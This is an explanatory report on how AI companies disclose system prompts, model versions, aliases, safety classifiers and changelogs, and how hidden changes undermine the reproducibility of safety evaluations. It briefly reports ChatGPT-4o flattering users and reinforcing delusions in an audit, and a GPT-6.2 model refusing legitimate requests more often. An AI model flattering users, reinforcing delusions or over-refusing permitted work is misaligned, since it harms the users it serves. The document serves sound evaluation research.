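# What AI companies disclose about system prompts, model versions and updates, and whether safety researchers can rely on it

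## What lies between a request and a model's answer

AI companies such as Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models) sell access to their language models over the internet. A customer's program sends text to an application programming interface (API), and the company's servers return the model's answer. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, usually stay on the company's servers. Much safety research uses the same API. Researchers send a model hundreds or thousands of test requests and count how often it deceives, gives dangerous help or refuses, but they see only the requests they send and the answers they receive.

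Before a user receives a model's answer, the company may have added instructions to the request, pointed the model name to a newer version, filtered the text, or updated its server software. Each of these can affect the answer, and the company decides how much to disclose about them. Companies describe some of this in technical documentation, changelogs (dated public lists of changes) and policy documents. How far safety researchers can rely on those disclosures depends on what they need to know, as following a single request shows.

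### One request from start to finish

Companies may combine some of these steps or run them in another order, but the parts are broadly the same. The request includes a model name, which the company's software matches to a particular set of weights. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model with its own name. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot, and the company can later point it to a newer one. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, lists gpt-5.6 as an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

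The servers then assemble the text for the model to read. This text often begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company, an outside developer or both. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked and reconstructed prompts, describes system prompts as the layer where product teams set an assistant's identity, tools, output format and refusal behavior. Researchers who use an API can write their own system prompt or send none, but the company may still add text. Anthropic stated in documentation from October 2025 that it automatically includes a special system prompt when a request gives the model tools, which are functions the model can call, such as web search.

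A safety classifier, a separate automated check that can block a request or an answer, may also examine the request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories of request that the company's classifiers can decline, including cyber harm, biological harm and help with building competing AI models, and warns that harmless work can trigger most of them. Customers can switch on a fallback so that a different model answers the blocked request. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic's servers may send later turns of the same conversation directly to the substitute model. A long test conversation can therefore start on one model and finish on another, although the response names the model that answered.

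A router assigns each request to one of many servers, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that successive requests are likely to run on different chips. Each server processes several customers' requests at once, in a batch whose size depends on traffic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1. The code adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so other people's traffic can slightly alter a researcher's result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the unexplained variation in model outputs to this effect.

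The weights turn the assembled text into a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next, tokens being the words and word fragments that models read and write. The software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. At a temperature of zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. Temperature is one of several sampling parameters; another, top_p, limits the choice to the most probable tokens. Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities at $T=1$. The software adds each token it picks to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends.

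The answer may not reach the user in full. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers have been able to stop an answer partway through since the Claude 4 models. OpenAI checks some agent work with its GPT-6 Astra model for signs of misalignment during the work, and this check can halt a conversation for review.

### What makes a finding attributable

An answer $y$ to a request $x$ is thus a random draw from a distribution that depends on the whole system:

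$$y \sim F(x;\ W, A, S, C, R, I)$$

$W$ stands for the weights, $A$ for the text that the company adds, $S$ for the sampling parameters, $C$ for the classifiers, $R$ for routing and $I$ for the inference code, the software that runs the model. Engineers call everything around the weights the serving infrastructure. When researchers report that "the model" gave unsafe answers 30% of the time, they have measured a property of $F$, and they need further assumptions to treat it as a property of $W$.

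An attributable finding is a result that a researcher can trace to a known model and configuration. The researcher either knows all six inputs in the formula or has good reason to think the unknown ones don't affect the result.

Refusals show how easily this fails. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts under several system prompts. On borderline and dual-use prompts, changing the system prompt made no visible difference to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper interprets this as a sign of filtering upstream of the model. If so, a refusal rate for these models mostly measures $C$. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a model trained to refuse very firmly could produce the same pattern.

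Researchers choose the request $x$, and they choose the model $W$ to the extent that its name identifies it. They also write some of the text around the request. They now have less control over the settings $S$. OpenAI does not let customers set the temperature or top_p of GPT-6 Astra, or obtain its log probabilities. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells customers to omit sampling parameters, and customers cannot turn off the reasoning that the model does before it answers. On Amazon's cloud, the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top_p to be 0.99 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

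Settings that researchers can control can still distort a comparison if left at their defaults. Anthropic offers an effort setting that controls how deeply a model thinks. It defaults to high on Claude Fable 5.2 and to medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a study that compares the two models without setting it also compares two effort levels. The company runs $C$, $R$ and $I$, and outsiders have little control over them beyond choosing whether to use a fallback.

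Other fields have the same problem. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026) lists opacity, randomness and hidden configuration among the threats to software-engineering studies that rely on language models. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) warns that in simulations with language-model agents, a hidden prompt could prevent an agent from showing the behavior under study.

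Researchers need different things from a company depending on whether they want to repeat a result, detect a change or learn what changed. To repeat a result, they need the company to keep the old weights available and the rest of the system close to what it was. Detecting a change requires less, because regular measurements can reveal a shift in an API's outputs, though Chauvin and colleagues note that their own test cannot tell a model update from an infrastructure change. Knowing what changed generally requires the company to explain it. OpenAI did so on September 25, 2026, when it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same. Researchers who had tested the models on images before the fix could no longer repeat the original test, although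 they now knew what had changed.

### A worked example: 60 unsafe answers in March, 36 in June

Suppose a research group tests a model for some unsafe behavior. In March the model shows it in 60 of 200 trials. In June the group sends the same prompts to the same model name and finds it in 36 of 200. The rate has fallen from 30% to 18%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

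$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times 0.70}{200}+\frac{0.18\times 0.82}{200}}\approx 0.042$$

or about 4.2 points. The observed gap is 2.8 times as large. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap of this size or more, in either direction, would appear in roughly one comparison in 200. A 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 4 to 20 points.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and trials that share a server or a session may not be. It also assumes that the group set out to test only this behavior. A group that tracked 50 unrelated behaviors would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one shift this large even if nothing had changed.

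Even if the drop is real, several explanations fit it:

- The company moved an alias to a newer snapshot, and the new weights produce the behavior less often.
- The company edited the text that it adds to requests, or changed the default for a setting that the group had left unset.
- A stricter classifier now blocks some of the requests or answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* records one such update, to the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on August 6, 2026. It reached Anthropic's own platform first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so for a time the same model could behave differently depending on where a customer had bought access.
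- With fallback on, a different model answered some of the requests, and the group did not separate those answers out.
- The company fixed a bug in the inference code, or began to serve a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money.
- The group's own measurement changed. Many groups use a second language model to grade answers, and if that grader also sits behind an API, it may have shifted too.

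The group can check the last of these by grading the March answers again in June. It can also count refusals. If blocked requests rose by about as much as unsafe answers fell, the classifier is the most likely cause. The group would need the company's help to tell most of the others apart. A fixed snapshot name would not be enough to identify the cause because, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the router, classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay the same.

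The cause of the drop matters for safety. If new weights caused it, the model's tendency toward the behavior has probably weakened. A filter would leave that tendency as strong as before, and the behavior might resurface with any prompt the filter misses.

Something very similar happened in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), in which Himmelreich asked a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. Pulling it diverts a runaway trolley, which kills one person and saves five. On March 5, 2026, the model answered "Yes" in 30.3% of 1,000 requests. Nine days later, with the same prompt and default settings, it answered "Yes" in 14% of 100 requests. The API reported the same model version both times. Rates were stable within each session, and the same formula gives the 16-point gap between them a standard error of about 3.8 points.

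Himmelreich suggests that a change to OpenAI's safety filters or another part of the serving infrastructure caused the drop in "Yes" answers. Outright refusals rose from 13.7% to 21%, which is consistent with a stricter filter but accounts for less than half of the drop. Himmelreich had not recorded the field in each response that identifies the server configuration, and the cause remains unknown.

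### Consumer apps, APIs and local copies

A test in the ChatGPT or Claude app measures a different system from a test through the API, even when the model has the same name. In an app, the company supplies the system prompt, and the product may add memories of earlier chats, files and search results. Anthropic says that the safety checks for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 scan all of this material, so content that the user never typed can trigger a block. After a block, the apps switch to another model by default, and the conversation stays on that model unless the user switches back. API customers have to turn on this automatic switching themselves.

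The companies' promises also differ between the app and the API. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, commits the company to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behavior through system messages in its consumer products. OpenAI also offers API customers a model name, chat-latest, that tracks the model in ChatGPT. It updated the model behind that name on October 7 and again on November 24, 2026, so a study of what ChatGPT users currently get has to accept that the model may change. An app is the right place to study what the public encounters, but the API is better for claims about the weights because it leaves fewer unknowns.

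A researcher who locally runs an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, controls most of what lies between a request and the answer. The researcher has the weights, writes all the text that the model reads and sets the sampling parameters. No classifier or router intervenes unless the researcher installs one. Thinking Machines showed that even the effect of batch size can be eliminated. It sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed on the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued a sentence about the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This code was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, it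 took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

Researchers cannot keep local copies of closed models, which they can reach only through the company's servers. An open-weight model loses much of its advantage when a researcher rents access to it from a hosting company instead of running it, because the service can change even though the weights are published. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Their figures by provider work out to about one suspected change per year of monitoring for an open-weight model and one every four years for a closed one, though the closed-model rate is based on only three changes.

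## The system prompts that companies publish

The system prompt is easier to disclose than anything else a company adds to a request, because it is ordinary prose that fits on a web page, but few companies disclose it. Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and its pages show most clearly how much such disclosure can help a researcher.

### Anthropic's dated prompts

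On August 26, 2024, Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced on X that the company would log changes to the default system prompts of Claude.ai and its mobile apps. Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* (2024) reproduced the post, in which Albert added that the system prompt did not affect the API. The first entries were dated July 12, 2024.

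In October 2025 Anthropic kept all the prompts on a single page, which ran from Claude Haiku 4.5 back to Claude 3 and marked changes between versions in bold. By September 2026 it had moved to an index with one page per model. Some of these pages hold several dated entries, such as the Haiku 4.5 page, which has the original prompt of October 15, 2025 and a revision of January 18, 2026. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so an auditor who noticed a change in the app that January can use the entries to check whether the prompt had changed before attributing it to new weights.

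Comparing two versions takes a few minutes. Adding ".md" to a page's address returns the prompt as plain text, and any file-comparison tool can then list the lines that Anthropic added or removed. The software developer Simon Willison has automated this, as he explained in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). His public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, has a file for each model and model family, and he back-dated its history to match Anthropic's entries. A script checks for new versions once a day, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarizes the changes. Willison uses it partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize instructions that may be influencing its answers.

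Anthropic's archive may have gaps. In November 2025, Willison recorded that the company had added a passage about rude users to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on November 19. His description of the Haiku 4.5 page in September 2026 mentions only the October and January entries. He may have left out the November entry, but researchers who depend on these pages would be safer saving dated copies.

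### From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

Willison's comparison of the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 shows how much a prompt can change between two closely related models. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest in its line, and Anthropic now lists it as a legacy model behind Fable 5.2.)

The largest addition concerns copyright. Anthropic now instructs Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, in whole or in part. Once Claude has declined a request, it should also decline reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude should rely on its own knowledge of the date and ignore what the user says about it. Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken days earlier that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics in its training data.

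A related passage covers images, including those that Claude draws by writing code. Claude should not draw a known character, even in a new pose or style. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude identifies the character as Sonic, declines, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison made the same request, Fable 5.1 replied with almost the same sentences and also offered the axolotl. This is good evidence that the published passage was in his chat, because a model would be unlikely to produce that wording without it.

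Anthropic also asked Claude for shorter answers. Claude should keep responses "focused, brief, and concise", minimize caveats, and give a high-level summary when asked to explain something, unless the user specifically wants depth. It should avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

Some smaller edits matter more for safety research. Anthropic dropped explicit rules meant to discourage emotional dependence, such as one against inviting users to continue the conversation. It also rewrote the guidance on illegal drugs so that Claude may describe overdose signs and dangerous interactions but should decline to give dosing protocols. A study of companionship or drug advice that compared the two models in the app would therefore also be comparing two sets of instructions.

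Suppose such a study found that Fable 5.1 refuses requests for lyrics much more often than Fable 5 did. The new copyright passage in the system prompt is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic changed the weights in the same release. As long as both models remain available through the API, a researcher could separate the two effects by running each model with each prompt. If the new prompt raises refusals in both models, it is probably responsible. If Fable 5.1 refuses more often under both prompts, the new training or a new classifier is a better explanation.

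Sometimes a model's answer depends almost entirely on the system prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for almost three weeks to comply with US export controls. In August Willison quoted a notice about the suspension from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, whose training data ended before it happened. According to the notice, Claude's only information about these events comes from that text. A user who asks about them in the app with web search off can therefore get a correct answer that the weights could not have supplied.

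### What Anthropic leaves unpublished

Anthropic states the limits of its disclosure in *System prompts*, the index to these pages. For each current model, it publishes one version of the core prompt, which applies only to "some chats with web search turned off". All chats with web search on, and some with it off, use an unpublished version. Updates to the prompts do not apply to the API.

The word "some" means that a researcher who turns off web search still cannot know whether a particular chat used the published version, and Anthropic does not give the share of chats that do. The October 2025 page had no such caveat. It described a system prompt that the apps used at the start of every conversation, and a reader could easily have taken the published text for the whole prompt, though it was already incomplete. In May 2025 Willison had written that Anthropic published "most of" its prompts,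 and he had turned to leaked copies for the instructions about tools.

The October 2025 prompts show signs of missing text. The Haiku 4.5 prompt included an instruction for Claude to suggest that users turn on web search, while the Sonnet 4.5 prompt included one to search without asking permission. The two prompts evidently came from different product settings, so comparing them would mix differences between the models with differences between the settings. Both prompts also mentioned reminders that Anthropic may append to the user's message in long conversations, but did not include their text. This is a problem for researchers who study how chatbots behave over dozens of turns, because the instructions may change partway through the test.

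Willison found another gap in the published Fable 5.1 prompt. The published Fable 5 prompt said that Claude could use a tool called end_conversation if a user mistreated it and continued after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt does not mention the tool. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, the reply said that Claude should try several times to redirect the conversation, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continues. The reply attributed these rules to a separate block of instructions, one of several that follow the core prompt depending on which features are on. It listed other blocks for memory, past chats, web search and file creation.

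A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, since models can invent instructions, and Fable 5.1 could have learned about the tool in training. But the account fits Anthropic's description of the published text as only a core prompt. If the account is right, Anthropic moved and changed the rules, and anyone who read only the published pages would have concluded that Anthropic had removed them. A deletion from a published prompt is therefore poor evidence that Claude no longer receives the instruction.

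Different analyses of "the Fable 5.1 prompt" can use different texts. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) bases a similar comparison on a leaked copy.

Willison also noted that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent, or Claude Cowork, another agent product. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said the company had cut the Claude Code prompt by 80% because its newest models work better with fewer instructions (The Decoder, *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*). A researcher whose tests of Claude Code span that change cannot compare the old and new prompts on Anthropic's pages.

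### xAI, OpenAI and Google

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and credited only Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, with publishing system prompts for their leading models. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, found no such disclosure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or the three Chinese developers it assessed.

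xAI began to publish its prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. In one respect its repository went further than Anthropic's pages. By November 2025 it included the prefix prompts that xAI inserted into requests to Grok models through the API, which is exactly the text that an API researcher otherwise cannot see.

The repository was never a reliable record of what Grok received. xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts by Grok in July 2025 on prompt text that did not appear in the published history. Willison pointed this out at the time in a post now collected in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, and urged xAI to replace its manual updates with automatic ones. Grok's website also exposed prompts for several personas, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The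 institute's list of the repository's contents does not include these prompts.

The repository is also out of date. As of September 2026, xAI had last updated it on November 18, 2025, although it had changed other repositories that month. In between, xAI added features to Grok's web and mobile apps, and it released Grok 4.6 on August 12, according to AI Toolbox's *50 Best Grok Prompts for 2026 (Copy and Paste)*, a software vendor's guide. xAI probably changed its prompts during that time. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. For current versions of Grok, the repository is best treated as a historical source.

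OpenAI describes some changes to ChatGPT's system prompt without publishing the text. On January 22, 2026, it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" for GPT-5.2 Instant in *Model Release Notes*, its list of changes to the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the update would make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The heading shows that OpenAI changed the system prompt, but many other entries don't identify which part of the system changed. In March 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", but didn't specify whether it had retrained the model or edited its system prompt.

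OpenAI is more open about Codex, its coding agent. The public code for the command-line version contains prompts, including an instruction for GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI withholds the prompts for its chatbot, whereas Anthropic publishes its chatbot's prompts and withholds those for its coding agent. As far as the institute's comparison and Willison's later survey show, Google publishes neither the prompt for the Gemini app nor a dated history of it.

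### How the Model Spec differs from a system prompt

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of intended behavior, applies more widely than Anthropic's prompt pages, covering the models behind all of OpenAI's products, including the API. OpenAI uses the Spec to guide training and evaluation, whereas a system prompt is part of the model's input each time it answers.

OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people to read. It covers the model but leaves out much of the surrounding product, such as memory and monitoring. OpenAI usually writes it to describe behavior zero to three months ahead, and acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it.

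OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow the Spec, using test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The older models are at a slight disadvantage because OpenAI judged them against more recent policies. Anyone who assumed that GPT-5.4 Thinking behaved as the Spec describes would have been wrong in about one in eight of these scenarios.

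The Spec's dated versions are useful for tracking what OpenAI intends. In the latest revision, for example, OpenAI changed the status of its rule on controlling side effects, the unintended consequences of an agent's actions. Users can now override the rule, which had been at the "root" level that no one can override in a conversation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Researchers who test agents for reckless actions need to know this, because it affects which results count as failures. But they cannot tell from the revision when, or whether, any particular model began to act differently.

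A model can also change before or after the Spec does. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on October 3, 2025 to respond better to users in distress, and expanded the Spec's guidance on mental health on October 27. A researcher who used the Spec to date the change in ChatGPT's behavior would have dated it more than three weeks too late.

Researchers can experiment with a system prompt, which is its most important difference from the Spec for tracing the causes of a model's behavior. They can remove a paragraph, resend the request and see whether the behavior disappears, but they cannot do this with the Spec once OpenAI has trained a model on it. In the Spec, OpenAI does make promises about prompts, including one never to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot easily check that promise while those messages are unpublished.

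### What a published prompt can explain

When a researcher finds a behavior in a consumer app, a published prompt can show that the company had written a certain instruction by a certain date. If the instruction matches the behavior, the researcher can test whether it produces the behavior by adding and removing the text through the API. The evidence for a link is strongest when the app's answer repeats unusual wording from the prompt, as with the axolotl. The absence of an instruction proves much less, because the relevant text may be in a version or block that the company has not published.

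Two audits show how much of a model's behavior can remain unexplained. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half in the chat app and half through the API. Another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions. For the API, they used the model names that OpenAI provides for reproducing ChatGPT's behavior. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, and the app version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. Each condition had only 14 conversations, but the main results held whether people or a model graded them.

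A hidden system prompt could explain the difference in ChatGPT-4o, but so could routing. OpenAI wrote in its release notes for October 3, 2025, that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model. If any of the app conversations took place under that policy, GPT-5 Instant may have written some of the "ChatGPT-4o" answers, including the referrals to help. Researchers could not have learned this from the full text of ChatGPT's prompt.

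In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether system prompts explain the differences between apps and APIs. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the app and the API, within seconds of each other. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search and other tools. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests changed some answers but did not reliably close the gap. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not confirm that the app and the API run the same model snapshot. System prompts could therefore still be a cause of the gap, but the result shows that adding the best available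 copy to API requests is not a dependable way to reproduce an app.

Published app prompts have even less bearing on a finding from the API. According to Anthropic, an edit to the Claude app's prompt cannot explain a change in API results. But companies can still add text to API requests. Anthropic's documentation has described a separate system prompt for API requests that include tools, and the prefix prompts in xAI's repository show that xAI has also inserted its own text. API researchers need to know about these additions, and the prompt pages for the Claude apps do not cover them.

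## Model names, snapshots and changelogs

Researchers who use an API can check the model's name and the company's changelog to find out whether a model has changed since they last tested it. The name may identify one fixed snapshot, and the changelog may record changes to the rest of the system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google follow different naming rules, and their changelogs cover new products much better than changes to existing ones.

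### Names with and without dates

Anthropic and OpenAI used to put dates in the names of their snapshots. OpenAI did so for GPT-5 and for earlier models, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is the snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 29, 2025. Anthropic's API also accepts claude-sonnet-4-5, an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. If a paper gives only the alias, readers have to work out which snapshot it pointed to at the time.

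Anthropic stopped putting dates in model names with its 4.6 generation. It says that claude-sonnet-4-6 is the name of a single snapshot, not an alias, and that any updated version will get a new name. It calls the belief that such names lead to the latest version a common misconception. The mistake is easy to make because claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same format, is an alias that can move to another snapshot.

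One snapshot can also have several names. Claude Haiku 4.5 is claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on Anthropic's API and claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google's cloud, while Amazon adds a prefix and a suffix. Since classifier updates can reach these platforms at different times, a study should report both the model it tested and the platform it used.

OpenAI's recent names are harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for that model, explains that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version" so that performance and behavior stay consistent. Its full list of the model's snapshots and aliases contains only one name, gpt-6-astra. OpenAI may intend this as a permanent name for one set of weights, as Anthropic does with its undated names. But OpenAI does not say so there, and it has pointed undated names to different versions before.

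On January 13, 2026, for example, OpenAI pointed the name gpt-realtime-mini, a small voice model, to a snapshot from December 15. It also moved four other audio and video model names that day. It gave the dated name of each older snapshot, so researchers in the middle of a study could switch to that name and keep using the same model. GPT-6 Astra has no dated name. If OpenAI updated the model under its current name, researchers could tell old results from new ones only if they knew the dates of the update and of their tests.

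### Fixed weights and changing infrastructure

Anthropic says that it does not update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". On the same page, it says that the infrastructure around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally causes minor differences in behavior. It also says that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave unexpectedly.

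The two statements are compatible if the promise covers only the model, not the service around it. In the formula from the first section, Anthropic holds $W$ constant but can still change $C$, $R$ and parts of $S$ and $I$. The promise is still useful. If the research group in the first section's worked example had tested claude-sonnet-4-6 in both March and June and trusted Anthropic's promise, it could rule out new weights, but it would not know which part of the infrastructure had changed.

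The promise is hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define "configuration". Sampling logic would ordinarily count as configuration, yet Anthropic lists it among the things that can change. It is also unclear from the page whether the promise covers default settings or the system prompt that Anthropic has added to requests with tools. A cautious researcher would rely on the promise for the weights and treat the rest as uncertain.

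Anthropic's description of the differences as "minor" may be accurate for most customers but wrong for safety researchers. Adjusting a classifier's threshold changes the outcome only for requests that score near it. If an update blocked one more ordinary request in 10,000, hardly any business would notice. But researchers who study refusals deliberately write prompts near the threshold, and the same update might block one more in ten of those. Their measured refusal rate would rise by ten percentage points even though the model's weights stayed the same, as promised.

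### The moving name chat-latest

OpenAI designed the alias chat-latest to follow the model in ChatGPT, and says it will regularly update the snapshot behind it. Earlier aliases included a model number, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest. Since May 2026 the alias has had no number, so its name stayed the same when the model changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI set or updated the alias six times between May 5 and November 24, about every 41 days on average, so a three-month study that used chat-latest would almost certainly have covered more than one model.

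The changelog entries for these updates are nearly identical. Each gives the date, the group of ChatGPT users whose model the name now tracks, and the model family OpenAI recommends for commercial products. The entries link to further information but don't describe any change in behavior. To find out what changed, a researcher has to match the dates with those in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a separate list for users of the app. For the November update, Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) identifies the new model in the app's Chat tab.

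| Update in 2026 | What chat-latest tracked, according to the API changelog | The new model in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| June 24 | The latest Instant model | GPT-5.5 Instant, updated to follow complex instructions more reliably and use less templated formatting |
| August 6 | The latest model for Plus and Pro users | An updated GPT-5.6 Sol, with more reliable facts and more focused answers |
| October 7 | The latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users | GPT-6 Sol, which can add interactive elements and start to answer while still thinking |
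| November 24 | The latest model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users | A version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation |

The group of users that the alias represents has also changed. In June it tracked GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI called its most-used model in ChatGPT. In August OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan, while chat-latest followed the model for Plus and Pro users. In October Free and Go users moved to GPT-6 Luna, and Plus and Pro users moved to GPT-6 Sol. Since August, researchers who use chat-latest to study what the public gets from ChatGPT have instead been studying what subscribers to the more expensive plans get.

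OpenAI's descriptions rarely cover the behaviors that safety researchers measure. The June notes discuss shopping advice and formatting but do not mention refusals, deception or flattery. System cards, which describe a model's testing and risks, can contain more relevant information. According to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), OpenAI reported in the November model's card that the model refuses legitimate requests slightly more often than its predecessor and sticks more closely to OpenAI's defaults when users are entitled to change them. Schock wrote the article with AI assistance, so anyone who relies on these details should check the card. If they are right, a study of excessive refusals that spanned November 24 would find an increase that OpenAI had already measured but had not mentioned in the changelog entry.

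OpenAI also does not name the snapshot that each update replaces, although it did so for the voice models in January. Someone who tested chat-latest in September cannot request that version again after October 7. The general API model gpt-5.6-sol is probably not an exact substitute, because OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for the chat experience in August and left the models in its other ChatGPT products unchanged.

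### Gemini names that lead to newer models

Google can point a model name to a different model even when the name contains a version number. In its changelog for the Gemini API, Google (2026) announced on February 26 that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on March 9. On March 9 it wrote that it had shut the model down and that the name now pointed to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. A researcher who had read the February notice would reasonably have expected requests to the old name to fail, but they returned answers from the new model.

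Customers can at least tell from the "preview" label that a model is temporary. But on October 8, Google began redirecting requests for two models it had labeled "generally available", the term it uses for finished products. One of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was eight weeks old, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it until the end of the year. Google announced the deprecation and the redirect together in the October 8 entry, and the changelog contains no earlier notice of either.

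More redirects followed, as recorded in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Google's changelog.

| Name in the request | Model that answers | Start of redirect in 2026 | Notice of the redirect in the changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-pro-preview | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | March 9 | None, but 11 days' notice of a shutdown |
| gemini-3.5-flash | gemini-3.6-flash | October 8 | None |
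| gemini-3.7-flash | gemini-3.8-flash | October 8 | None |
| gemini-2.5-pro | gemini-3.8-flash | December 1 | 29 days |
| gemini-2.5-flash | gemini-3.5-flash-lite | December 1 | 29 days |
| gemini-4-argon | gemini-4-carbon | December 15 (planned) | 14 days |

A redirect keeps a business's product working, but an error message would be safer for research because it stops the experiment. Suppose a group tested gemini-3.7-flash in September and ran the same script again in November. The script would work and the group's records would show the same model name, but the answers would come from gemini-3.8-flash. Unless the group had read the changelog or checked the details of each response, it might report a difference between two models as a change in a single model.

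The December redirect also sends Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to a different product line, a newer Flash model. Releasebot lists several incompatible changes. The replacement does not accept sampling parameters, or requests in which the customer writes the start of the model's answer. Safety researchers use such "prefilled" answers to test whether a model will continue harmful text that someone else began. They could not repeat those tests on the replacement to compare it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

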